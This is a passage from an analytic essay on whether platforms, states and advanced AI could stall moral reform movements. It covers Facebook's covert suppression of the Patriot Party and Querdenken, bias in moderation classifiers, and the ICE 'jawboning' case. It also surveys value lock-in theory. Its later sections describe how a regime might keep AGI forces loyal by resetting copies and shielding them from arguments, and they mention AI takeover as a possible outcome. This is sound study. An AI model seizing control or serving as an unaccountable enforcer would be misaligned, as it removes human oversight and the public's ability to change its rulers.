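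In April the task force reasoned that an individual may question an election result, but a movement that amplifies the question can damage democracy, and that there is "harm in the way movements shift norms". It was responding to a lie about an election, which most people would agree was harmful. But the reasoning is alarming as a general principle, because moral reform movements exist to shift norms. A company that had applied it in 1965 could have tolerated one man who said that homosexuality was not a sin and suppressed the group he founded.

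Some employees worried that the company was favoring one political side. A senior security official told the Journal that Facebook would disrupt a movement only if it had compelling evidence that a tightly knit group was behind it, and that the group was connected to real-world harm and committed to breaking the rules. That is a much narrower test than the task force's. But outsiders couldn't check which test staff applied, because users who hadn't been removed would never know Facebook had acted unless it disclosed this. Those users couldn't appeal, or complain at rallies as the founders of Stop the Steal could about their ban.

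### Whether Facebook stopped the party

The task force said its own work had kept the party from growing as large as Stop the Steal. Larry Glenn, treasurer of a group called the American Patriot Party of the U.S., partly agreed. He told the Journal that his group had grown largely because Facebook directed like-minded people to it, and that it went dormant after Facebook removed it.

But Trump didn't join the party, which was also a serious problem for it. He had reportedly discussed the idea during his last days in office, but his campaign then disavowed a Patriot Party fundraising effort, and in a speech at the end of February he said he wasn't starting a new party. A party for Trump's supporters could hardly survive that, whatever Facebook did. The American electoral system also makes it very hard for third parties to succeed.

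Facebook's own figures don't settle whether it suppressed the Patriot Party. Only 1.1 per cent of the members of Stop the Steal groups that Facebook had acted against also joined a Patriot Party group that it acted against. Amplifiers pushed the party's name, but less active members of the network rarely took it up. The task force interpreted this as successful suppression, but the same pattern would appear if few people wanted a new party. The group that gained 105,000 members in eight days suggests there was demand, at least in January.

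Facebook could have tested the effect of its limits by restricting a random sample of Patriot Party groups and comparing them with the rest. Neither the report nor the Journal's account describes such a comparison. The limits probably explain why the name faded from the site so quickly, but Trump's refusal probably did more to end the party itself. The task force also thought that its action against Stop the Steal might have helped the Patriot Party grow by removing a competitor.

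The case is only partly an example of early detection, because staff found the party by watching people they had already mapped. They also described the work as very manual.

### The Querdenken experiment

Facebook thought the Patriot Party operation had worked well enough to try the approach on Querdenken (roughly "lateral thinking"), a loose German movement against Covid restrictions. Its supporters included vaccine opponents, conspiracy theorists and some far-right extremists. The movement officially endorsed nonviolence, but German intelligence had put it under surveillance after people attacked police at its protests.

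In April 2021, some of the employees who had worked on the Patriot Party began testing whether they could deprive Querdenken of new recruits and weaken the ties between its members. They demoted its content in news feeds and stopped many users from receiving notifications about its posts. One researcher wrote that it could be a good case study for the future.

Facebook announced a public policy only in September, ten days before Germany's federal election. *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) described a new rule against "coordinated social harm", which let the company act against a network of genuine users who worked together to break its rules. Facebook then removed fewer than 150 Querdenken accounts, pages and groups, and left much of the movement alone. Gleicher, the company's head of security policy, wrote that this network had consistently broken the rules, whereas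 the company told the Journal that Querdenken as a whole was not a chronic offender. Both statements can be true, because the network was only part of the movement. But the secret experiment in April had apparently aimed at the wider movement.

The removals were also imprecise. *The big delete* (2021), an Associated Press story published in Dawn, reports that Reset, a British non-profit critical of social media companies, found many similar posts still online. Many of the comments that disappeared came from people arguing against Querdenken. The political scientist Simon Hegelich told the AP that Facebook was probably right about the misinformation but was still intervening in one of the biggest issues of the election.

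Facebook hasn't published the results of the April experiment. Large protests against Covid rules resumed in Germany that winter, and organisers relied heavily on the messaging app Telegram. If Facebook had any effect on the movement, it wasn't enough to prevent these protests.

### Slowing every viral post

Some Facebook employees had long argued that the company should instead slow everything that spread very fast, whatever it was about. In late 2019 Kang-Xing Jin, a senior executive, warned colleagues that the company's design disproportionately spread false and inflammatory posts. He wanted to reduce viral sharing without ending it. Other suggestions included removing the reshare button and lowering the limit on group invitations, which was then 2,250 a day.

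The best-studied proposal was to limit "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of sharers rather than directly from someone they know. In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist estimated that controls on them would cut political misinformation in links by 25 per cent and halve the number of photos carrying it. In an undated planning document, Facebook staff also wrote that this kind of demotion had "proven effects" on misinformation and inflammatory content.

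Executives used the measure only in emergencies. John Hegeman, who then oversaw recommendations in the news feed, argued that most viral posts were fine and that people would visit Facebook less often if it removed some of them. A company spokesman later objected, more convincingly, that the measure was blunt and reduced harmless speech as much as violent rhetoric.

That bluntness is mostly an advantage for a moral reform movement, since nobody has to decide whether the movement deserves to grow. But a neutral rule can have unequal effects. In an invented example, each share of a post leads to 1.2 more on average, so shares per round grow about sixfold over ten rounds. If friction cuts the average by a fifth, to 0.96, each round is smaller than the last and the post dies out. A post that leads to 2 new shares each time would drop to 1.6 and still spread widely.

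Friction therefore hurts weakly spreading messages most, and unpopular moral views often spread weakly. It also favours people with millions of followers, who can reach a large audience without resharing. But friction would hardly affect a small group whose members already know one another, so it is much less dangerous to an emerging movement than a team of analysts with a map of its members.

A rule that covers all political content can favor current norms. Facebook promised before the 2020 election to stop recommending political groups, but The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) reports that it kept recommending some. If Facebook had kept the promise, the burden would have fallen mostly on people who wanted change, whatever their cause, because people who are content with current norms seldom need a political group to defend those norms.

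### Errors that fall on minorities

Facebook's approach to the Patriot Party relied on software to judge which communities were unusually hateful or violent. Such software has made systematic mistakes about minorities.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, tested Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. They ran it on tweets from 80 drag queens who had appeared on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* and from other well-known accounts, including those of Donald Trump and several white nationalists. Some drag queens had higher average toxicity scores than any of the white nationalists. The drag queens' averages ranged from about 17 to 38 per cent, compared with about 21 to 29 per cent for the white nationalists and about 22 per cent for Trump.

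The explanation is that drag queens call each other by reclaimed slurs and trade mock insults. According to earlier research cited in the study, this custom helps prepare gay people for real hostility. White nationalists, by contrast, can express contempt in polite words. The study measured only scores and doesn't show that Twitter hid any of these tweets. But if Facebook's staff had run their method on the drag queens, they might well have found a closely connected network with a high rate of apparent hate speech.

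Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with dialect in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets that human raters had labelled. It wrongly flagged as offensive almost half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, but only about one in ten of those in the English that white Americans tend to use. The bias came partly from the raters, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers prompted them to think about its dialect or its author's likely race.

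Both studies predate modern language models, which interpret context much better but may still show the same bias. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models produced harsher judgments of speakers of African American English in hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal trials, even when the models' direct statements about Black people were positive. The study didn't test content moderation, but its results are a reason to test newer moderation systems before trusting them.

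In 2017 YouTube admitted that Restricted Mode, an optional filter used by many schools and libraries, had hidden videos by gay and transgender people that it should have allowed. After YouTube corrected the filter, 12 million more videos became available in that mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik revealed that TikTok had told moderators to limit the reach of disabled users. TikTok's lists of restricted accounts also included gay and fat people. TikTok said it had wanted to protect them from bullying.

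Palestinians have the best-documented complaint. Meta (formerly Facebook) commissioned the consultancy BSR to review how it had handled posts during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR's 2022 review found no intentional bias, but found that the company had wrongly removed a larger share of Arabic content than of Hebrew content. One reason was that it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Someone had also put the hashtag for al-Aqsa, one of Islam's holiest mosques, on a block list after confusing it with the name of an armed group.

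Meta took more deliberate steps after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta normally hid comments only if its software rated them at least 80 per cent likely to be hostile, but lowered this threshold to 25 per cent for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the software's estimates were accurate, three out of four comments just above the new threshold were not hostile. Meta faced the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe for autocrats, and chose to accept many more false alarms.

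Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Meta had removed or suppressed content about Israel and Palestine. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. The organisation had asked the public to send in examples, so the cases can't show how often Meta made mistakes with content supporting each side.

Unlike the Patriot Party operation, these errors weren't meant to stop a movement. But they don't average out over time, because a system that misreads a community's ordinary speech will keep misreading it, and new moral views often start in communities whose speech strikes outsiders as obscene or threatening.

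### Looser rules and official pressure

In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, lifted some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender, and set its moderation software to concentrate on the most serious violations. It also stopped limiting recommendations of political content, a policy that on Instagram had covered social issues too. The company estimated that one or two in every ten of its recent removals may have been mistakes.

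The new rules let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, which Meta would previously have treated as hate speech. That spring the company reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the last quarter of 2024, along with a small rise in bullying and harassment. A despised movement might now find it easier to speak but face more abuse when it does.

Meta was still susceptible to pressure from officials after it loosened its rules. In January 2025 Kassandra Rosado created a Facebook group, ICE Sightings – Chicagoland, where people posted about the activities of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. That August, Mark Hodges's company launched Eyes Up, an app that collects videos of ICE operations. By the end of October, the group had disappeared from Facebook and the app from Apple's App Store.

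*The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Goldman, 2026) is a law professor's account of the case that followed ("jawboning" means officials pressing private companies to suppress speech). Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, had publicly alerted Pam Bondi, then attorney general, and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, to the Facebook group. Bondi and Noem both publicly took credit for its removal. Bondi also told Fox News that the justice department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting agents' locations, and that Apple had done so. Apple removed Eyes Up and other apps at about the same time.

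The safety argument was stronger for some of these apps than for others. ICEBlock showed where agents were in real time, and a gunman had just carried out a deadly attack on an ICE office in Dallas. *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025) notes that Apple already banned apps that warn drivers of drink-driving checkpoints, and that in 2019 it had removed a map that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. Hodges says that Eyes Up doesn't show live locations and that his company checks videos before publishing them. Apple had reviewed and accepted the app in August, but later told him that it broke a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content".

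Apple has stood by its decision to remove ICE tracking apps. In a July letter to Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, the company cited concerns about the safety of agents (MacRumors, *Apple Explains Why It Removed ICE Tracking Apps Last Year*, 2026). Raskin challenged that explanation in September (Mendes, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*, 2026).

Rosado and Hodges's company sued the officials in February 2026. In April a federal judge, Jorge Alonso, found that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment. Facebook and Apple had found nothing wrong with the group or the app, but changed their minds as soon as officials contacted them, amid what Alonso called thinly veiled threats of prosecution. In May, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) barred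 officials from pressing either company, formally or informally, to keep the group or the app offline. The government agreed in November to make the injunction permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech organisation that brought the case.

The ruling binds the government but not the companies, so the judge couldn't order Facebook or Apple to restore anything. Eyes Up is still available on its own website and on Google's app store, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). A separate lawsuit concerns ICEBlock, which existed only on iPhones.

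This case is weak evidence about AI, since a human activist found the Facebook group by ordinary means and opposition to ICE was not a small movement by then. It is much better evidence that a reform movement can't count on a platform's owners to stay sympathetic or to resist an unsympathetic government. In 2021 Facebook used its power against a movement that supported Trump, and in 2025 it removed a group that Trump's officials disliked.

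The case is also unusual because the plaintiffs could prove what happened. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a similar case against the Biden administration because the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials had caused particular removals. Rosado and Hodges succeeded partly because Bondi and Noem had boasted in public. If officials had privately asked Facebook to demote the Chicago group, its members would have seen fewer posts and had no evidence to take to court.

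## Whether a pause in moral change could become permanent

In the historical cases where suppression worked, such as Germany and Spain, the movement or its cause eventually came back. The argument's fifth premise is that no other source of change will ever make up for the movements an authority stops. Most writers on this question consider AI more capable than today's, so they rely more on theory and simulation than on measurement.

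### Two definitions of lock-in

The most detailed treatment is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought. They assume that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

In their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of the powerful. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The term applies only to a condition that lasts at least millions of years.

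The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on who is able to make a change. For example, an immortal dictator might be able to free the press tomorrow but never do so. Because change is possible, it's unclear whether Ord's definition covers this case, whereas Finnveden and colleagues' definition clearly does.

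They admit that their definition treats a tyrant's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument, but is unlikely to hear a convincing one. A small reform movement would have a chance only in that society.

Their definition also concerns only powerful actors. Ordinary people's moral views might keep changing for centuries without affecting how anyone governs. Freezing, in which new views can't spread enough to change a society's norms, is therefore a different condition, and either could occur without the other.

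### What has ended regimes before

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, but mostly don't address how likely it is. They list four things that have brought down or changed governments and explain why each might stop doing so.

| Source of change | Example | How advanced AI might remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Nazi rule after 12 years | One power dominates the world, so no rival is left |
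| Ageing and death | New leaders relaxed Soviet and Chinese rule after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems don't age, and new medicine might stop people ageing |
| Technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Nothing major is left to invent, or no invention could help a rival catch up |
| Internal rebellion | Serbian police ignored an order to fire in 2000 | Automated forces obey, and vastly outnumber any rebels |

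Foreign pressure can work without an invasion. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Removing all such pressure would take a world government or something close to it. A world government has been technically possible only for a short time, so Finnveden and colleagues think its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

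Ageing may do less to limit dictators' rule than it seems. The researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way first, so one who didn't age would gain little extra time unless the other threats were gone too.

New technology has often changed morals without any campaign, as the washing machine did, according to research that Sauer cites. A world with nothing left to invent would lose this source of moral change as well as its social movements.

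Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside, or when the rebels defeat forces that stay loyal. Replacing soldiers and police with AI would prevent the first, and having enough AI systems would prevent the second. This requires AI that reliably does what the regime wants, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could get by with solving an easier version of this problem, because its AI would need only human-level ability and wouldn't have to compete with anyone else's. If the problem proves too hard, they expect AI to end up ruling, which would not restore ordinary politics either.

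In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a regime might keep its values fixed. A dominant government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it, then give it control of the army and police. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check them, as if Americans could ask James Madison what the US constitution meant.

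Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that a regime could store its values without error. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal while learning about a changing world. But a regime that feared disloyalty could stop its systems from considering arguments that had changed the minds of other copies, or halt philosophical progress. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate completely and still survive.

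### Finding the next reformer inside the party

The economist Bryan Caplan studied succession in a 2008 book chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Totalitarian regimes have been fairly short-lived, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent or a matter of luck. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he says that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can keep producing leaders who believe in it, but that while freer countries exist, it has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they see abroad weakens their faith. On his blog, in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan writes that China was "amazingly lucky" that Mao's death brought Deng Xiaoping to power and not another Maoist fanatic.

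Caplan therefore most fears a technology that solves the succession problem and a move towards world government. The latter is now a practical subject. In January 2026 Forethought published a series on international projects to build AGI, including a paper on world government by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

One solution Caplan imagines to the succession problem is early detection. In a passage he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, a regime uses genetic tests to keep people prone to critical thinking out of the ruling party. Software that reads officials' messages now seems a likelier tool.

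Screening officials is much easier than screening a population, because there are fewer of them and the base rate is higher. Suppose one in 20 candidates for high office secretly wants reform. If a detector correctly classified 99 per cent of reformers and 99 per cent of loyalists, about 84 per cent of its flags would be correct, compared with about 0.1 per cent in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example of a whole population. Wrongly flagging someone would also do the regime little harm, since it would only pass over a loyal official for promotion.

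Officials have strong reasons to hide their doubts, so an AI system built to detect those doubts would miss many of them. Still, removing even half of its potential reformers could help a regime last longer than breaking up a few more discussion groups would.

### Where early detection matters

Early detection of a moral reform movement would matter much less once a regime had loyal automated forces. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant AGI-run regime would need to control at most three things: powerful weapons, escape into space, and the spread of ideas. They doubt that it would need to control ideas, because a population that can't threaten the regime can believe what it likes. Such a regime could ignore abolitionists even if they published, recruited and marched.

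They allow two exceptions. The regime's AI might stay loyal only if it was never exposed to certain arguments, in which case the regime would have to stop those arguments from becoming common. The regime might also rely on an older kind of AI because it was more predictable, and would then have to stop anyone from building a better kind.

MacAskill thinks a dictator might not even need the surveillance. Most of the beings in such a world would probably be AI systems whose makers had chosen their preferences, and parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could fill the world with people who sincerely approved of the regime, so there would be no secret dissent to find.

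A regime that wanted to watch everyone could probably afford to. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably at least matched a human brain's. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a 100-fold fall would bring the cost below $900 a year.

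Early detection of movements is most useful to a government that still depends on people to enforce its orders. If East Germany's police had been machines that always obeyed, the crowds in Leipzig would have been no more dangerous to its leaders than a few activists. Detection could help a government that relies on human enforcers survive until it no longer needs them.

The argument therefore overstates the link between detection and lock-in. Better detectors alone wouldn't bring lock-in much closer, and loyal automated armies could cause it even if every detector failed. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, which may be a more relevant sign of lock-in risk than any measure of how well the software spots protesters.

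### From ten years of control to a million

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that societies resemble molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but is hard to change once it cools. One of his examples is ancient China, where Confucianism was one philosophy among many during the period of the hundred schools of thought. The Qin dynasty imposed a rival doctrine and collapsed after 15 years. The Han dynasty that followed came to favour Confucianism, which remained the main official doctrine for most of the next two thousand years.

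Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls MacAskill's pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity contentious. The Chinese case supports this pattern only partly. Confucianism lasted a very long time as official doctrine, but it did not stop moral change. Buddhism arrived from abroad and spread widely, and Confucian scholars reinterpreted their tradition more than once.

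In the 2025 essay, MacAskill also explains how a short period of control could become a very long one. If the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will keep power for 10 years, they could use that time to find ways to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of staying in power through each period, the first period lasts 10 years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. They would have a 42 per cent chance of lasting 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. If their chance for each period were 80 per cent, their chance of lasting that long would be 2 per cent.

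The result depends mostly on the assumption that each period is as safe as the one before, despite being twice as long. For that to hold, the yearly risk has to halve each time. If it stayed at its first-decade level of about 0.5 per cent, the leaders would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on rulers finding new ways to make themselves safer long after they have dealt with the obvious dangers. AGI might make that possible, but no past government has come close to doing so.

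Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), gives another reason to expect lock-in eventually. An open society has endless chances to become locked in, and even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it indefinite. The argument works only if escape is practically impossible. If an open society had a 1 per cent chance of closing in any century, and a closed one had a 1 per cent chance of opening, society would be open about half the time in the long run.

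### Lock-in without repression

Moral change might also stall without anyone trying to stop it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI models and their users could reinforce each other's existing views. Models learn people's beliefs from their writing and ratings, then repeat those beliefs to them. People take the answers as independent support and become more confident, and the next model learns from these more confident people.

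Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps making their own noisy measurements. People tell the AI what they think, the AI combines their views, and people update on the result as if it didn't already include their own opinions. The AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's view a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a view as much as one's own.

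The group settles on a false answer and never corrects it whenever (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights λ₁ and λ₂ just over 0.1 are enough. If both are 0.2, the product is about 4, so each trip from people to the AI and back roughly quadruples the echoed confidence. People's own measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence each time, so they soon have almost no effect.

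The condition looks easy to meet in the example because the AI treats 100 users as 100 separate witnesses. If it averaged their views instead, λ₁ would be 1 divided by the number of people, and the condition would reduce to λ₂ being greater than 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

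They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model read everyone's views and presented a summary as an expert authority, and the simulated people updated their opinions. On all four subjects, the group drifted to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one subject, the group began split between two camps, but after 200 rounds almost everyone held the same view.

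Minority opinions disappeared in this simulation even though no one censored them. But the researchers had told the simulated people to consult the authority and specified how much to trust it, and the simulated people never gained any new evidence or personal experience.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that people mentioned in 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, then measured the variety among the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

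If a feedback loop exists, variety in users' messages should start falling faster when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. This happened at all three testable version changes. Over the year, however, the variety of moral and political concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

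Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer data, so people may have started using it for different things. The measure also records only which subjects people raised, not what they thought about them, so a thousand people arguing about abortion would count as less varied than a thousand people agreeing about many subjects.

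*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers lock-in for a single person, in which an AI system keeps them "unnaturally" attached to one set of preferences while they interact. This could matter for moral reform if personal assistants became very common. A movement needs people who are slowly changing their minds, and an assistant that always served someone's past preferences might make them less likely to change. Nobody has yet shown that this happens on a scale that would affect a society.

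Reinforcement of this kind could combine with state control. Chinese rules from 2023 already require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a government can influence what chatbots say as well as the people who use them.

### Hanson's objections and rivalry between states

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responds to MacAskill's book by arguing that an immortal ruler wouldn't necessarily have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, and software decays even though it is also immortal.

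Finnveden and colleagues reply that organisations change partly because they have to replace their members with people who think differently, whereas a regime could keep resetting its AI systems to their original state. This answers the comparison with firms better than the one with software. Software usually decays because the world changes while the code stays the same, and a regime would have the same trouble applying a fixed constitution to situations its drafters never imagined. It could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but doing so would do it great harm if it had rivals.

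Hanson also thinks immortality wouldn't let anyone take over the world, because that would need one AI to get far ahead of all the others very suddenly, which Hanson considers unlikely. Hanson sees a greater danger in MacAskill's proposed "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then debates its values for centuries. This would need institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries, and those institutions could themselves freeze values. MacAskill acknowledges this problem in his book as the "lock-in paradox", that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. If some lock-in is unavoidable, MacAskill would prefer values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory", according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023).

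Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove, but thinks it might end anyway. The first country to develop very advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months. The major powers could also agree to divide up territory, or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody tried to conquer anyone.

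Even lasting rivalry between states might not protect moral change. Competition puts a state at a disadvantage when its values make it weaker, for example by leading it to ban useful science. Jailing gay people or treating animals cruelly is much less of a disadvantage, so the values behind those practices could survive even fierce competition. Rival states help reformers more when people can see a freer life abroad, as East Germans could, but a state with good control of its borders and internet can limit what they see.

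### Rulers who change their minds or misread their people

A dictator might eventually give up power or come to see that a rule is wrong. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would set up a permanent institution that they couldn't revise if they changed their minds. They also think most people might end up with similar values if they reflected for long enough.

MacAskill expects less moral progress from dictators. Such progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, and dictators can avoid that. People who gain such power may also be unusually cruel or self-absorbed. If a dictator were immortal, a society's rules might change only if the dictator did. In an ordinary dictatorship, the dictator's death usually ends that dependence within a few decades.

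Well-meaning rulers could also do harm, because most people are confident about their own morals. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be grateful for how much moral progress they thought there had been. He concludes that nobody should lock in today's Western values either.

Rulers also make mistakes. MacAskill expects AI forecasting to make these mistakes much rarer, but forecasts depend on what people reveal, and frightened people hide their views. Rulers can also ignore good advice, as East Germany's leaders did in 1989, and they might ignore it from an AI too. But these mistakes bring down governments only when someone can exploit them, and a ruler with loyal automated forces could survive being badly wrong about public opinion.

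### AI that helps reformers

AI may also speed up moral change. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Moral views may be harder to shift than beliefs about facts, but the experiment is evidence that AI can do more than echo what its users already think.

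Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that technology has also given rebels new tools, such as the internet and encrypted messages. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes a passage in which Ord says the two sides might stay in balance or the advantage might shift towards freedom, but there is a credible chance that it will shift towards control. A government can usually buy more computing power than its critics, and it can ban their tools. The critics' best advantage is that an AI model can translate, explain and argue for a new view at almost no cost, so ten people could reach an audience that once only a national organisation could reach.

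The strongest version of this hope is that better reasoning leads everyone to similar moral conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues grant that if this is true, a regime that used AI to think hard about ethics couldn't stay fixed on arbitrary values. Only regimes that refused to think about some questions could keep such values fixed, and a ruler who wanted lock-in would have strong reason to refuse.

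### How long a pause the evidence supports

| Outcome | What it requires | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A delay of years or decades | Fewer attempts at reform, or more failures | Several historical cases, though nobody has measured what AI adds |
| A freeze in one country for generations | Willing enforcers, determined rulers, and little influence from abroad | One strong historical candidate, Spain, and plausible ways for AI to help |
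| Global value lock-in | Reliably loyal AGI, rulers who want lock-in, and no effective rivals | Theory only |

The evidence about detection, fear and platforms shows that authorities can reduce both the number of attempts at reform and the share that succeed. The earlier waiting-time calculation implies that even moderate reductions in both could delay reform by decades.

A freeze in one country is a reasonable fear where the state already controls borders, media and police. China and Iran come closest, but both still rely on large numbers of people to enforce their rules, and Iranian women have changed what they wear in public anyway. Automating enforcement would make a freeze much more likely, because the state would no longer need so many people to cooperate. Until then, a change of leader or an economic crisis could still end it.

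Estimates of the chance of global lock-in are only rough guesses. In a book chapter, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He later wrote in an Econlib post (2008) that anyone whom the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking it too seriously. In a later article, 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It assumes that a dictator who had the technology and tried would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, but stresses that it is very unsure of this figure.

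MacAskill gives a broader and higher estimate, that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure includes good outcomes as well as tyranny, so it isn't an estimate of how likely moral progress is to stop.

None of these estimates covers a freeze that lasts a few centuries and then ends. The 300 years Spain went without organised Protestantism are far fewer than Caplan's threshold or the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, although about a dozen generations lived through them.

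## When early suppression is defended, and what rules could limit it

Some small movements ought to be stopped, and murderous movements are as vulnerable at the start as reform movements. After Hitler's failed coup in Munich in November 1923, the German authorities banned the Nazi party and jailed him. He was free 13 months after the coup, the ban ended in early 1925, and he became chancellor in 1933. Continuing to suppress the party while it was weak might have prevented tens of millions of deaths.

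### The case for acting early

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a clearer case, because the police had grounds to act before its worst attack. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 they released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police moved slowly, partly because Aum had legal status as a religion. They planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. Two days earlier, Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

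In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon even if they would suffer greatly for it. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them, so states would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless preventive policing or global governance becomes much stronger. He calls its truth an open question.

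To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. Monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

Bostrom also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, a detector would have to clear 99.99 per cent of innocent people to keep to that ratio.

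*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development may not continue. Bostrom himself concludes only that his hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance, one that other considerations might outweigh.

Bostrom also limits the argument to activities that a very large majority strongly condemns. That limit wouldn't protect a reform movement, because in 1950 a very large majority of Americans strongly condemned homosexuality. Limiting it to acts of mass destruction would be much safer. He does warn that ubiquitous surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose itself on people with unpopular beliefs, and that a captured world government could mean "game over for political progress".

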